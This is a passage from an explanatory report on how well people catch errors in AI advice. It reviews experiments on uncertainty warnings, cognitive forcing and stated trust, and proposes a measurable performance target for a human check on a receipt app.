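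Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, examined why people find it hard to judge such answers. Their 301 participants read a model's answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers calculated how often people gave a higher estimate to a right answer than to a wrong one, the same measure that the sepsis studies used. People scored about 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing, while the models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

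The researchers then simulated a system whose wording matched its confidence by keeping only people's responses to answers worded that way. People got better at estimating whether the model was right, but no better at answering the questions themselves. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but lacked the knowledge to find a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. A warning therefore has to include an alternative action the user can take.

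Kim and colleagues cite earlier work by Bansal and colleagues in which a numerical confidence score improved performance on two simpler language tasks, but they note that even experts often misread numerical uncertainty. Bo and colleagues highlighted the words to which a model gave low probability. Over-reliance on the logic problems fell from 56% to 38%, but under-reliance was 48%, against 34% without highlighting. The difference in under-reliance could be chance, but highlighting did not significantly improve the overall balance. A word's probability is also a poor guide to whether a statement is true, so these results might not apply to a well-calibrated confidence score.

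### Forced second looks

A designer can also make it harder to accept an answer without thinking, which researchers call cognitive forcing. For example, the system can require people to answer first, or make them wait for its advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026) groups this with other methods that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that cognitive forcing could reduce over-reliance in an experiment on choosing healthier food.

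Bo and colleagues tested a version in which the model gave its reasoning but left people to work out the answer. On the logic problems, over-reliance fell from 56% to 37%. On the bean task, if any move towards the advice counts as reliance, over-reliance fell from 85% to 57%, but under-reliance rose from 9% to 33%. Many people apparently decided that doing the last step of the calculation themselves wasn't worth the trouble. Relative to the time spent on their first attempt, people given only the reasoning also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as those who saw the answer directly.

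Answering first may also make people suspicious of good advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people decided whether two faces matched before they saw the AI's answer. They were more confident when they rightly rejected wrong advice than when they made mistakes, but they were not more confident when they rightly accepted correct advice.

Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment, including the comparison group, answered before seeing the advice, so they probably over-relied on it less often than people who see the advice immediately.

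### Decisions and stated trust

Several of these experiments also asked people how much they trusted the system. The answers often failed to match what people did.

| What people saw | Effect on decisions | Effect on stated trust or confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about weak areas (Cabrera and colleagues) | Better than working alone in two of three tasks | No significant change |
| First-person doubt (Kim and colleagues) | Agreement with the AI fell from 81% to 75% | Willingness to use it fell from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5; belief in its trustworthiness did not change |
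| Wording matched to confidence (Steyvers and colleagues) | No improvement in accuracy | Confidence matched the model's accuracy better |
| General disclaimer (Bo and colleagues) | Better reliance on logic problems only | Lower ratings for helpfulness |
| Highlighted words (Bo and colleagues) | Less over-reliance on logic problems | Lower ratings for helpfulness and accuracy |

Trust and behaviour can move in opposite directions. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes an experiment on diagnosing strep throat in which greater agreement with the AI coincided with lower stated trust. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians' confidence did not follow the system's accuracy, although they were right 62.5% of the time when it suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. A survey in which users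 say they will check the output is therefore poor evidence that they will do so.

### The objection that laboratory tasks differ from work

Most of these experiments used short, artificial tasks. Paid volunteers have less reason to be careful than a doctor with a patient, and they can't ask a colleague or order another test. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* notes a similar limitation in its own experiments, in which physicians had much less information than in a clinic and could choose between only two actions.

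A trial in real clinics gives some support to this objection. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by those who did not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The physicians evidently did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the notes could also be similar because the physicians made little use of the chatbot, so the comparison does not show whether they would have caught its mistakes.

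Laboratory conditions can also make people look more careful than they are. Volunteers may guess that researchers are testing whether they will accept bad advice. The systems in these experiments were often wrong, on half the questions in Kim and colleagues' study and on 30% of the later mammograms. At work, someone might approve hundreds of correct outputs before meeting a wrong one, and by then may have stopped looking closely. The language models in the older experiments made more mistakes than current ones do, so people using newer models may get less practice at finding errors.

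The laboratory figures are therefore a poor basis for predicting how often a particular group of users will catch mistakes. But a team won't have a better figure until it tests its own users on their own work.

### A performance target for the human check

A human check needs two figures, just as an automatic check does: the share of wrong outputs that people correct, c, and the share of right outputs that they replace with wrong ones, w. If the system's own error rate is e, then:

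final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

The errors people make when a system's suggestion is right are easy to overlook. Very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment corrected 45.5% of wrong suggestions, but they also gave a wrong rating in 17.7% of cases where the suggestion was right. If they did the same with a system that was wrong only 5% of the time, their final error rate would be about 19.5%, compared with 5% if they accepted every suggestion. They would probably accept more suggestions from such an accurate system, but then they might also correct fewer of the wrong ones.

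A recent trial shows how a team could measure these rates. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to groups that each assessed six written cases with a language model. According to the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the trial tests a reminder of the model's usual accuracy, combined with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The main question is whether physicians accept fewer incorrect recommendations. A product team can copy this design by planting known errors, randomly choosing who sees the warning, and counting each group's responses.

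Suppose that the receipt app shows each total beside the photograph and asks the customer to confirm it. If the company wants to count this as a safeguard, the clause might run:

*When the app shows a wrong total, at least 80% of customers shall correct it before they submit the claim. When it shows a right total, customers shall change it to a wrong one in no more than 1% of cases. Testers shall measure both rates with at least 100 customers who have used the app for a month, and shall plant one wrong total among each customer's ordinary receipts. They shall take the planted errors from those that the automatic check has missed, and staff shall correct them before payment. Testers shall repeat the test whenever the screen, the warning or the model changes.*

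With 100 customers, the check meets the 80% target at 95% confidence if no more than 13 miss the planted error. Planting ten errors for each of ten customers would require fewer people, but one careless person could account for many of the misses, and frequent errors would make everyone more alert than usual. The source of the planted errors also matters, because a wrong total that passes the automatic check may also look plausible to a person.

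If customers miss the target, the company can change the screen and test it again, or have a clerk check a larger share of receipts. Until customers meet the target, the company should assume they catch no errors when it calculates the final error rate.
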